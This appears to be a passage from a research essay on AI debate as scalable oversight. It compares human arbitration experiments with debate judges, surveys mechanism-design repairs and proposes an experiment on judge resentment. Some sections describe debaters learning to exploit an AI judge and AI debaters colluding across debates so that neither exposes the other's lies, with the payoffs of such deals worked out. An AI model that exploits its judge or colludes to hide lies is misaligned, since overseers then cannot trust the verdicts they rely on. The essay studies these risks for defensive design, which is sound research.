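| Michael and colleagues, AI advocates | 78% | 80% | 1.12 | 1.20 |

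In the experiment on COVID-19 claims, debate doubled the advantage of honesty compared with consultancy. However, the judges in the debate condition were already right 63.2% of the time before hearing any arguments, so a system rewarded whenever these initial judgments agreed with it would have gained 0.53 by being honest, out of a possible 2. Much of the incentive in debate therefore came from the judges' existing beliefs. On questions people know nothing about, the incentive can come only from the arguments.

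In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose judging oversight methods by the "agent score difference", which measures how strongly a method favours truth-telling over deception. They tried it on debate.

Even a large advantage over consultancy doesn't show that debate worked for the reason its theory gives. In the theory, a lie fails because the opponent refutes it. Replacing a consultant with two debaters lets each side answer the other, but it also lets the judge hear both sides, and that alone may have helped the judges in these experiments.

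In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used an AI judge to separate the effect of refutation from the effect of reading a case for each answer. In their "double consultancy" condition, the judge reads both cases, but neither advocate has seen the other's. Any gain from debate over double consultancy must therefore come from refutation. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested this condition with human judges, so their results don't show how much refutation contributed.

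### When both debaters get better

Training would make both debaters more persuasive, and the incentive to be honest will survive only if the honest side keeps winning as this happens. Testing debaters at one skill level cannot show whether it will. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on two kinds of question when the debaters are unpractised. With expert debaters, the added skill helps the honest side on the first kind, raising accuracy to 85%, but helps the dishonest side on the second, lowering accuracy to 45%. The advantage of honesty starts at 0.8 for both kinds, then rises to 1.4 on the first and falls to −0.2 on the second.

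Among the experiments with human judges, the one by Michael and colleagues comes closest to varying the advocates' skill. Their human advocates argued better than their AI advocates, and judges were six points more accurate with the human advocates in debates but six points less accurate with them in consultancy. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, in which skill makes a debate more informative but helps a lone adviser mislead. But neither result was statistically significant, and both could reflect other ways in which people and AI systems differ.

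If most of the wrong debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues catalogued came from poor quotations by the honest side, a more skilful honest debater should win some of those cases. But a more skilful liar could also exploit inattention more often, and a list of errors cannot show which effect would be larger. Khan and colleagues did find that judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but their comparison of human judges across protocols used debaters of a single strength, all copies of GPT-4-Turbo that chose the best of 16 drafts for every argument.

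Work on training has used AI judges, with mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues found that a judge became more accurate after debaters trained to win against copies of themselves. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate was the most successful for a given gap in ability between overseer and overseen, but all four games worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

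An experiment with people would have to be large to detect such trends. To distinguish 70% accuracy from 75%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, researchers need about 1,250 independent verdicts at each level of skill. Rahman and colleagues had 448 verdicts on debates, many of them from the same people.

### Persuasion without an opponent

AI systems have become more persuasive than the best human speakers researchers could recruit, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with one persuader about it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation,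 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In pooled data from this experiment and the second, 48% of people who initially disagreed with the position supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a charity.

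Much of the AI systems' advantage came from writing more and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI system down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted AI (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

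These experiments measured how far a persuader with no opponent moved people's opinions on policy questions that had no correct answer, so they do not show that AI debaters would mislead a judge. In a debate, both sides have the same abilities. If each can shift the judge by 13 points, the shifts cancel unless one answer is easier to argue for, and the incentive to be honest then depends on whether the easier answer is the true one.

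A language model's advantage over people seems to be smaller when an opponent can answer back. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model faced human experts in two-sided debates, and five people rated each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth among 21 debaters. The raters generally preferred its presentation and scored it higher for clarity and confidence, but found it no more convincing overall. The systems, topics and measures differ from those of Hackenburg and colleagues, so the opponent may not be the only reason for the smaller advantage.

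If a resentful or reluctant judge makes challenges too risky for Bob, the judge hears only Alice, and the research on persuasion suggests that she could then be very convincing. It also suggests that designers should give both sides the same word limit, because a debater who can present more information may win for that reason alone.

### Why AI judges are a poor substitute

AI judges cost far less than human judges, and much of the research on debate uses them. But in the experiments that tested both, the two responded differently to debates. Human judges outperformed AI judges under every protocol that Khan and colleagues tested. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debates about the same topics helped people but did not help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the model was given no instruction about what to believe, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical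 significance (p = 0.068).

Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o judge debates as particular people would by giving it their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters also knew these profiles, the model was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. The profiles made the model more accurate but did not make it agree with people more often. It matched the human verdict in 66.1% of debates with profiles and 67.9% without them. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about 61% of debates even if their errors were unrelated.

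The difference matters for UK AISI's safety case sketch, which relies on a model that imitates human judges, because debaters will look for claims on which the model and people disagree. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used only AI judges and warns that they probably fail to replicate human judgment, especially on subjective questions where a judge's prior beliefs matter.

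### Motives that the experiments did not measure

Between them, the studies by Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues recorded judges' verdicts, confidence, changes of mind, written explanations and background details such as experience with debating or AI. None measured whether judges reciprocate kind or hostile behaviour, or how willing they are to penalise a debater. Liu and colleagues also asked what had influenced the verdict, but their questions were about biased arguments, not whether the judge wanted a debater to win or lose.

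The study designs gave judges little reason to vote on such motives. Judges had to say which claim or suspect they believed, not which debater deserved a reward. The debaters were AI systems whose arguments researchers had prompted, and a verdict against them had no effect on their training. Judges may still have favoured the more agreeable side. A judge who believed the harsher debater but voted against it could report confidence and write an explanation that fitted the verdict. These data would not distinguish that judge from one whom the other side had convinced.

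## Whether the arbitration experiments tell us about debate judges

The arbitration experiments tested the kind of threat that is supposed to keep debaters honest, and people often didn't behave as the theory predicted. An argument that the same will happen in debate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Debate deters lies through penalties that equilibrium play never reaches.
2. People in the arbitration experiments often failed to make the off-path moves that deterrence required.
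3. Debate judges resemble those people.
4. Debate's incentive guarantee is therefore in doubt.

### Who carries out the threat

Debate does rely on unused threats, but AI debaters learn about them in training, where they often lie and often lose. Buyers in the arbitration experiments played a few dozen rounds at most and had to guess how sellers would react. A debater that tells the truth in only 1% of 10,000 training debates still sees 100 results. If honesty wins 90% of the time, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about six percentage points. Unfounded fears about what happens to honest players should therefore do less damage in debate than in the experiments, unless a debater stops trying true answers altogether.

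In the arbitration experiments, people usually failed to make the off-path moves when retaliation was cheap, as in the main experiment by Fehr and colleagues. They rarely failed when it cost more, as in the experiment by Aghion and colleagues, where buyers lied mainly because they mistrusted the sellers.

A computer imposed every fine in both experiments, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a person would hesitate to penalise a liar.

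Fehr and colleagues made the test easy. Honest play gave both sides equal payoffs, the buyer got most of the gain from an accepted counter-offer, and a seller who challenged correctly received the buyer's whole fine. They argue that a mechanism that fails under these conditions is even more likely to fail in more complex ones. This is a good argument about other arbitration mechanisms, but debate also gives people a different role.

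### Comparing the roles

| | Arbitration experiments | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who is informed | The buyer and the seller | The debaters; the judge knows only the arguments and what they can check |
| Who can be fined | The buyer and the seller | The debaters, through their rewards; usually not the judge |
| Who decides | A computer, which applies fixed rules to the parties' choices | The judge |
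| Who gains from the verdict | The buyer or the seller, in money | The winning debater; the judge gains only from being right, if at all |
| Who can retaliate | The buyer, by refusing the counter-offer; the seller, by challenging | The judge, through the verdict |
| What retaliation costs | As little as 15 for a buyer who told a small lie | A higher chance of a wrong verdict |

The people who retaliated were informed parties who had just paid a fine. In debate, the party accused of lying is Alice, and she receives no counter-offer that she could refuse. The judge has the role the computer had in the experiments, usually knows less than either debater, and has usually lost nothing when Bob objects.

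The model that Fehr and colleagues use to explain the refusals predicts that an ordinary debate judge won't retaliate. In this model, people have a grievance when they receive less than honest play would have paid them. A judge on a flat fee receives the same amount whatever Bob says, so even a very vengeful judge has no grievance. Predicting retaliation by this judge would require adding some other harm to the model, such as hurt pride. That may well be realistic, but the arbitration experiments didn't measure it.

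A buyer who had lied also knew that the seller's challenge was justified. Judges are rarely that certain, so they may not notice that irritation has influenced a close verdict.

### When the judge's own work is under attack

The two settings are more alike when the judge has a stake in the verdict. Suppose the engineer who wrote the software change judges the debate about whether it is safe. This judge knows a lot about the subject, loses something if Bob wins, and can retaliate immediately.

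There are then two separate reasons to rule against Bob. Let A again be the value of a correct verdict to the judge, and R the satisfaction of seeing the more agreeable debater win. Let D be what the judge loses if the verdict goes against their own work. The judge rules for Bob only if their confidence that he is right exceeds

1/2 + (R + D)/(2A)

If R is 0.2A and D is 0.4A, Bob needs the judge to be more than 80% confident. If he is polite and R falls to zero, he still needs the judge to be more than 70% confident, so rules about tone can remove only part of the problem. A designer can often remove D by assigning another judge, but this is harder when a debater argues against a widely held opinion.

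### When people stand in for the AI debaters

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes studying debate with human debaters, so that research can start before AI systems improve. Using human debaters also makes debate more like the arbitration experiments. A verdict may cause another person to lose money or feel embarrassed, so the judge may be more reluctant to give it. If debaters and judges swap roles, a debater can also retaliate for a harsh ruling. Experiments with human debaters might therefore overstate how often judges would reciprocate with AI debaters or hesitate to penalise them.

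Irving and Askell also describe two informal debates between human experts on theoretical computer science. In the first, even the layperson present sided with the liar, because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed. In the second, they let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the finished transcript to other judges. Questions help clear up misunderstandings, but they also give a judge more chances to like or dislike a debater. Comparing the verdicts of both kinds of judge on the same debates, over many debates, would help show how much personal contact matters.

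People may also apply norms of fairness to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) collected ratings of how appropriate it is to reject an offer in an *ultimatum game* between a person and a language model. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People rated rejection as less appropriate when the offer was higher. These ratings measure what people consider appropriate, so they don't show how a judge would treat an AI debater that seemed unfair.

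### Do language models reciprocate?

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models rejected low offers in the ultimatum game unless told to maximise their own payoff, though this varied with the model and the prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested rejected unfair offers more often after prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust, as people do. It adds that the models may have learned this from descriptions of the game in their training data.

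*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether models respond to the payoffs or repeat a familiar result. Twelve open-weight models received a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In one version, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more. Only the one model trained for reasoning set its acceptance threshold where these payoffs required. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never developed one. A model's refusals are therefore poor evidence of how much it would give up to retaliate.

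Models also differ widely in how they treat a partner over time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports how 25 models played 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine, then never in round ten, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it didn't reason backwards from the end.

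The second explanation fits some older models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, but did not defect in a known last round.

In a *trust game*, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) tested 20 models in this game and reports that how trustworthy a model expects others to be helps predict how much it reciprocates. So apparent kindness may partly reflect what a model expects of its partner.

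*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) covers a setting closer to debate, in which AI agents traded by email. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.18) if at least one of the trading partner's last five emails was misaligned. Comparing each agent only with itself reduced the figure to 1.42. For an agent that otherwise sent misaligned emails 10% of the time, odds 1.65 times as high would mean about 15.5%. Something else in the exchange could have caused both emails, but the association raises the possibility that a debater will start to mislead because its opponent does.

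### What reciprocity would change between AI debaters

In a strictly zero-sum debate, a wish to retaliate does not change how a debater ranks his moves. Suppose Bob's utility is his own score minus w times Alice's, where w is how much he wants to hurt her. Her score is the negative of his, so his utility is (1 + w) times his own score, which gives the same ranking. If he is kind and adds k times her score instead, his utility is (1 − k) times his own score, and his ranking changes only if he cares about her score at least as much as his own (k ≥ 1).

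A penalty for failed objections breaks this symmetry, because Alice doesn't receive what Bob loses. With an extra penalty of 2, a purely self-interested Bob objects to a lie if his chance of success is above 50%. This threshold falls to 40% at w = 0.5 and rises to 67% at k = 0.5, so a friendly Bob lets more lies pass.

Debaters might also trade favours across debates. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns answering first, and neither exposes the other's lies. If each gains 0.5 from outside the debate by lying on their turn, Bob would gain 2 points by exposing Alice now but lose 0.5 on each of his later turns. He would keep the deal only if he expected more than four further turns. If the debaters know which debate is the last and the partner is like Gemini 3 Pro, the deal should fail in the last debate, and therefore in each earlier one. The deal might hold with a partner that keeps cooperating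 to the end, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did.

The deal also requires debaters to care about more than the current debate, but a designer can reward each debate separately. UK AISI lists collusion between AI agents and the systems that monitor them as an open research problem. None of these models was trained to win the game it played, so their behaviour is better evidence of how debaters act before such training than after it.

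### Stakes, practice and the choice of judges

How much a judge loses by ruling out of spite depends on the pay for correct verdicts. With the 50-cent bonus that Liu and colleagues offered, a judge who was 90% sure that one side was right and ruled against it would have given up 40 cents on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the arbitration experiments, where many buyers retaliated at a cost of 2 cents for each dollar the other party lost, because an AI debater loses reward points, which have no exchange rate with money.

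Practice helps people who misunderstand the rules but may not change what they want. Fehr and colleagues gave some participants extra training, but a pair's average combined earnings still fell from 62 in the first five rounds to 47 in the last five. When these buyers could opt out, they did so 57% of the time, about as often as those with standard training. Debate judges may also have little feedback to learn from, since on the hardest questions nobody can tell them whether their verdict was right.

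Developers can choose their judges, whereas the arbitration experimenters invited students at random from a pool of volunteers. In their 2019 paper, Irving and Askell hope to find "superjudges", just as some amateurs have been found to forecast world events consistently better than most professionals. They suggest identifying good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of experts or of people who had more time. This test would not detect judges who hold grudges unless it included debates that attacked their own work or opinions.

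Averaging many judges in a reward model, a model trained to predict human verdicts, has mixed effects. Suppose 30% of judges are resentful and reject every hostile objection, while the rest uphold 80% of the justified ones, so that judges uphold 56% overall. If the model turns this percentage directly into a score, an exposed lie earns Alice −0.12 instead of −1. If the model always gives the more likely verdict, the lie earns her the full −1, but it earns her +1 once more than 37.5% of judges are resentful. The model might also learn to penalize a hostile tone in general, including in debates where the original judges would have had no reason to take offence.

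### An experiment that would measure transfer

A direct test would have people judge debates and vary whether they have a reason to resent the challenger. Participants would read a short text and estimate how likely each of two answers to a question was to be true. A random half would also write a signed defence of the answer they favoured. An AI debater, Alice, would then defend each participant's favoured answer, and another, Bob, would attack it. In half the debates, the answer would be false, and Bob would quote a passage that proved it false. In the other half, the answer would be true and Bob's challenge would be unfounded. Each participant would judge one debate of each kind.

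The experiment would vary three things independently:

| What varies | Versions | What a difference in verdicts would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Whose defence Bob attacks | The judge's own, or another participant's defence of the same answer | Judges protect their own work |
| Bob's wording, with the same evidence | Neutral or hostile | Judges punish an unpleasant manner |
| Bonus for a correct verdict | 50 cents or $5 | Judges give up a grudge when it costs more |

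The main outcome would be how often judges uphold justified challenges. How often they uphold unfounded ones also matters, because honesty depends on the gap between the two rates. Judges would also earn money for accurately estimating the chance that Bob was right. This estimate would not affect the debaters, and it would help distinguish biased beliefs from grudges or self-interest.

To connect the results to arbitration, the same people would make the buyer's final decision two weeks earlier. They would imagine that they had reported 240 for a good worth 260 and paid the fine, then choose whether to accept the counter-offer, with real money at stake. If the arbitration experiments are informative about judges, the people who refuse the counter-offer should change their verdicts most when Bob attacks their work or is hostile.

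About 500 judges would be enough to detect a drop from 85% to 75% in the share of justified challenges upheld, but a convincing negative result would need more. With 2,200 judges, each comparison in the table would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If neither hostility nor an attack on the judge's own work reduced the share by more than that, the result would count strongly against transfer. It would also count against transfer if verdicts did change, but no more among people who had refused the counter-offer than among those who had accepted it. This second test is less precise, because the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about six points if half the participants refused.

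A negative result would mean little if the provocation was weak. Debaters in training would search for whatever turned judges against a challenger, so the experimenters should first run a pilot to find Alice's most effective replies, then use those in the experiment. Another group of judges could rule on the same arguments from paid human debaters, to check whether people are a fair substitute for AI systems in such research.

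## Protocols designed for people who are not fully rational

The original arbitration mechanism failed when buyers retaliated against justified challenges or feared unjustified ones. Economists have since redesigned it for such players. Their redesigns change what the two parties to a dispute do, so a debate designer who worries about the judge also needs other changes.

### Making the seller angry at the right moment

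In the main experiment by Fehr and colleagues, sellers let most small lies pass because a failed challenge was so costly. The redesign, which Fehr and colleagues call the *retaliatory-seller mechanism*, charges the seller earlier:

1. The buyer and the seller report the good's value at the same time. If the reports agree, they trade at the price for that value.
2. If the reports differ, the seller pays a fine at once. The seller then either challenges the buyer's report or trades at the price it implies.
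3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine and receives a counter-offer, as before. If the buyer refuses it, there is no trade, but the seller pays nothing further.

A seller who reports honestly pays the fine only if the buyer's report differs, so the fine gives the seller a grievance just when a challenge is needed. It also leaves the seller with less to lose by challenging. The table applies the main experiment's prices and fines to a case where the good is worth 260, the buyer reports 240 and the seller reports 260.

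| | Original | Retaliatory-seller mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Seller gets without a challenge | 175 | −75 |
| Seller gets if the buyer accepts the counter-offer | 495 | 245 |
| Seller gets if the buyer refuses it | −250 | −250 |
| Chance of acceptance above which a challenge pays | 57% | 35% |
| What a seller must be willing to pay per dollar of harm to challenge, if buyers always refuse | $1.27 | $0.52 |
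| The same, if buyers accept a fifth of counter-offers | $0.83 | $0.23 |

Buyers accepted only about a fifth of counter-offers in the original design, so a seller who cared only about money would still stay silent. The redesign relies on sellers being about as vengeful as buyers and no longer assumes that people care only about money.

Fehr and colleagues prove that truth-telling remains an equilibrium under the redesign for every combination of buyer and seller for which it was one before, and becomes one for some others. But other equilibria can also appear. Suppose the seller expects the buyer to report 240. The seller can earn a certain 175 by also reporting 240, while reporting 260 and challenging earns more on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 86%. If the buyer is known to be vengeful, both may report the same false value. Fehr and colleagues construct a case in which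 this can happen under the redesign, although the buyer would have told the truth under the original.

The two parties can't discuss their reports beforehand, which should make it harder to agree on a lie because there are several small lies to choose from and only one true value. Fehr and colleagues report that the new mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency in the experiment. In the main version of the original mechanism, only 34% of buyers' reports were true.

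### Asking both sides at once

Fear of false challenges needs a different remedy. In the experiment by Aghion and colleagues, buyers told the truth about the valuable good 69% of the time when both sides knew its value, and 54% when their information was 95% reliable. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) develops two-stage mechanisms, called *simultaneous report mechanisms*, that are meant to work in both situations.

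The guarantee uses *initial rationalizability* instead of subgame perfection. At the start, each player expects the others to act sensibly and to expect the same of everyone else. After a surprise, though, players may believe anything about each other. Subgame perfection, by contrast, assumes that after the seller makes an unexpected challenge, the buyer and seller still predict each other correctly.

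A simplified, invented game shows how simultaneous reports can reduce the need for such predictions. A good is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer and seller report its value at the same time, and if they agree, the buyer pays half the reported value. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 50 and may then buy the good for 45. Buying makes sense only if the good is worth 70, so the buyer's decision reveals the value. The seller receives the buyer's fine if the seller's report matches that decision, and otherwise pays 50.

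| Good is worth | Seller writes | Seller gets if the buyer wrote the truth | Seller gets if the buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 35 | 95 |
| 70 | 20 | −5 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 70 | −50 | 35 |

The seller does better by telling the truth, whatever the buyer wrote, as long as the buyer will make the sensible purchase at the end. A buyer who understands this expects the seller to report honestly. When the good is worth 70, the buyer then earns 35 by telling the truth and loses 25 by lying. Nobody has to work out what a challenge reveals about the person who made it.

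This toy game does not remove the motive to retaliate. A buyer who lied and was fined could retaliate by refusing to buy at 45. This would cost the buyer 25 and the seller 145, so the buyer would pay about 17 cents per dollar of harm. That is more than the 2 cents in Fehr and colleagues' main experiment, but low enough to tempt some people.

Chen and colleagues found in experiments that a simultaneous report mechanism performed well at inducing truth-telling, both when the parties knew the value and when their information was imperfect. It produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms. It also led to efficient investment when both parties had to invest beforehand. People were willing to use it when they had the choice, whereas buyers in the main experiment opted out of the original mechanism in most rounds.

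### Making a false report an explicit lie

Some of the honesty in the arbitration experiments seemed to come from a dislike of lying, not from the fines. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) tested whether a designer can use this dislike deliberately. The 159 participants played in groups of two workers and a "staffer". Each worker was an expert or a beginner with equal probability, and only that worker knew which. The workers' reports determined their tasks and pay. The staffer made no choices but earned $5 if both reports were true, $3 if one was, and $1 if neither was.

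A beginner who claimed to be an expert usually lost no money. The false claim gave the other worker $2 more and the staffer $2 less, so two workers who always claimed to be experts could do well at the staffer's expense. Workers typed "Option A" or "Option B" under neutral wording, and "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert" under explicit wording. In eight of the fourteen sessions, workers could also decline to answer, which made a false claim slightly risky because it paid less if the other worker declined.

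| Share of beginners' reports that were true | Neutral wording | Explicit wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 20% | 65% |
| Two options, or decline to answer | 27% | 51% |

The wording had a much larger effect than the extra option, which had no statistically significant effect under neutral wording. With two options, 16 of 24 workers claimed to be experts in all ten paid rounds under neutral wording, but only 4 did so under explicit wording. Explicit wording also raised the staffer's average earnings by about $0.90 and lowered the two workers' combined earnings by about $1.

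Brown and colleagues drop the assumption that a choice's wording doesn't matter if the payoffs stay the same. However, the beginners in their experiment gained very little by lying, so it doesn't show how well explicit wording works against a strong temptation. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of ninety papers in which people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, which suggests that the dislike of lying often persists despite some temptation.

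A debate designer could likewise word the verdict as a statement of what the judge believes. A judge who might click "Alice wins" out of irritation with Bob may hesitate to type "I believe Alice's answer is true". This change is easy to make and could help with both reciprocity and reluctance. It won't help with error, because a mistaken judge believes the statement. Several debate experiments already ask judges which answer they believe, and this wording may have affected their results.

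### Fewer, simpler judgments

Simplifying the judge's task mainly reduces errors. If a verdict depends on ten judgments that are each right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the verdict wrong, it is right only about 60% of the time. In the dominant-strategy protocol of Li and colleagues, the judge answers a single question per run, although catching a lie may take many runs.

The evidence that simpler questions help human judges is mixed. The detective-story judges who focused on physical evidence were right more often, but this correlation doesn't show that the focus helped. When OpenAI's team made human debaters narrow their dispute to one sub-claim per round, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording. Someone also has to divide the argument into pieces that a judge can assess, and a true claim that can't be divided this way may lose.

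Simplification may also reduce reciprocity, because a judge who sees only the last sub-claim sees less of how the debaters treated each other. For example, a judge deciding which version of a library a computer is running has little reason to care that Bob was rude three rounds earlier.

Forcing the judge to choose between the debaters addresses reluctance, since the judge can't spare both, but it makes a confused judge guess. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that designers could also ask for a confidence level and discard the guesses. However, this would again let a reluctant judge avoid punishing either debater. A judge who doesn't want to condemn Alice could pick Bob and report 50% confidence, and the designer would discard the verdicts that should have punished her. If judges were paid for accurate confidence levels, they would earn less by doing this.

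### More judges and better-trained ones

Adding judges reduces the effect of random errors and of grudges that only a few judges hold. Combining votes improved accuracy slightly in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Adding judges helps correct a shared bias only if the new judges don't have it.

The debates about COVID-19 offer a rough illustration, since mainstream judges and sceptics were each right about 70% of the time. If a developer assigned one judge of each kind to every debate, and their errors were independent, the two would agree in 58% of debates and be right in 85% of those. The true gain is probably smaller, because both would tend to struggle with the same debates. This method also requires two judges per debate and gives no verdict in the other 42%.

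Training is meant to reduce judges' errors, and debate makes it especially necessary. If debaters become honest, judges will rarely see a lie exposed, and their skill at recognising one may fade or never develop. Designers could mix in practice debates that contain a planted lie and tell the judges afterwards whether they were right. Fehr and colleagues' results are encouraging, since sellers who received extra training challenged small lies much more often. But those sellers were parties to the dispute and, unlike debate judges, already knew the truth.

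The practice debates also measure how good each judge is, but this takes time. If 5% of debates are practice debates, a judge who decides 200 debates faces ten of them. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, ten practice debates give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing it to about eight points would take a hundred practice debates, so the judge would need to decide 2,000 debates in total. Practice debates need known answers, so they may not resemble the questions developers want to use debate for.

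### Hiding who said what

A judge who can't tell which debater made a claim can't use the verdict to punish a particular one. Hiding this information is supported by Falk and Fischbacher's theory of reciprocity, in which people react to what they think another person intended. Removing names and rewording hostile sentences neutrally gives the judge less evidence of intent to react to.

Anonymity can remove information that the judge needs. Cross-examination, for example, works only if the judge knows that the same opponent gave both of the conflicting answers. A system that rewrites the arguments could also change their meaning, so somebody would have to check its output. Anonymity also doesn't help when an engineer judges a debate about their own code, because they will recognise an attack on it whoever makes it. That judge needs to be replaced.

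### Checking the verdicts

Audits make a wrong verdict costly, which should discourage both grudges and reluctance. Let A again be the value of a correct verdict to the judge, and R the satisfaction of seeing the more agreeable debater win. Suppose a more reliable reviewer checks a share a of all verdicts, and the judge loses P for each wrong one that the reviewer finds. The judge then rules for the less agreeable debater only if their confidence in that debater exceeds

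1/2 + R/(2(A + aP))

If R is as large as A and there are no audits, the less agreeable debater can never win. If the reviewer audits one verdict in ten and the penalty is 10A, that debater needs the judge to be more than 75% confident. Auditing half the verdicts lowers this threshold to 58%.

A rare, heavy penalty and a frequent, light one are equivalent in the formula, but people may respond to them differently. In Baumann and Friehe's laboratory game, potential offenders responded to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Frequent audits with small penalties may therefore work better on human judges than rare audits with large ones, although they take more resources.

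A reviewer has to check verdicts in favour of Alice as often as verdicts against her. If only penalties lead to an audit, the easiest way for a judge to avoid being audited is never to impose a penalty. The reviewer also has to be right. On questions that nobody can settle independently, a judge does best by predicting the reviewer's opinion, and if both share a false belief, audits reinforce it.

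### Rules that leave the judge less to decide

A more radical change is to fix in advance how the arguments determine the winner. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), a judge publicly commits to such a rule, and two debaters who both want to win choose their arguments with the rule in mind. The judge can verify each argument but doesn't know what other arguments the debaters could have made.

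In one scenario, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went along with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each submits four historical examples. The politician checks these, and an economist who submits a false example loses. One side has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8, but either can easily find four, so a judge who only looks at the submissions learns nothing about which side has more.

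One rule solves this by ranking all possible sets of four examples at random before the debate. Whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. The side with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the side with 8 can form only 70, so the weaker side has the highest-ranked set only 0.2% of the time. The rule therefore favors the side with more evidence, even though the ranking has no connection with wages or productivity.

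Under this rule, the judge never weighs the arguments, so a grudge or a wish to be lenient can affect only the verification. The rule also corrects for the way debaters select evidence, which Sornwanee's judge ignored. But it favours whichever side has more verifiable examples, which can disadvantage true claims that have few. Heckett and Conitzer also assume that the judge can commit fully to the rule. A judge might abandon it after seeing an unwelcome winner, so a computer should apply it.

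*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) lets the overseer choose, but only from a limited set of options. In one example, a weak and possibly biased AI monitor chooses how to reward a stronger AI system from a menu of reward schemes set by a designer. The paper shows that the designer can build a menu from which the monitor's best choice always makes the stronger system take the action people want, even if the designer doesn't know the monitor's bias. For this to work, every other scheme on the menu must lead to an outcome the monitor likes less.

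This idea is appealing for debate because nobody would have to measure a judge's prejudices, but it doesn't transfer directly. The monitor observes the stronger system's bias and cares about how far its action is from a preferred one, whereas a resentful judge may not know which debater is lying and cares about who wins.

### One behavioural assumption for another

Each of these repairs drops one assumption about people and adds another.

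| Repair | No longer assumes that | Assumes instead that |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliatory-seller mechanism | People care only about money | Sellers are vengeful enough to challenge |
| Simultaneous reports | Players predict each other correctly after a surprise | Players expect each other to be sensible at the start |
| Explicit wording | Only payoffs matter | People dislike lying more than they want what a lie would bring |
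| Hidden identities | Judges don't care who wins | Judges can't guess who is speaking |
| Audits | Judges want the right verdict for its own sake | Judges respond to penalties, and reviewers are right |

A critic could reasonably expect the new assumptions to fail too. Fehr and colleagues' own analysis supports this worry, since they conclude that designers have to tailor a mechanism to the people who will use it. They leave open whether any mechanism of this kind works no matter how vengeful people are. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that economists still lack a systematic theory of which rules a designer can enforce when people don't behave as standard models assume. Even dominant strategies, which require no predictions about others, have "a varied record" of predicting what people do (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024).

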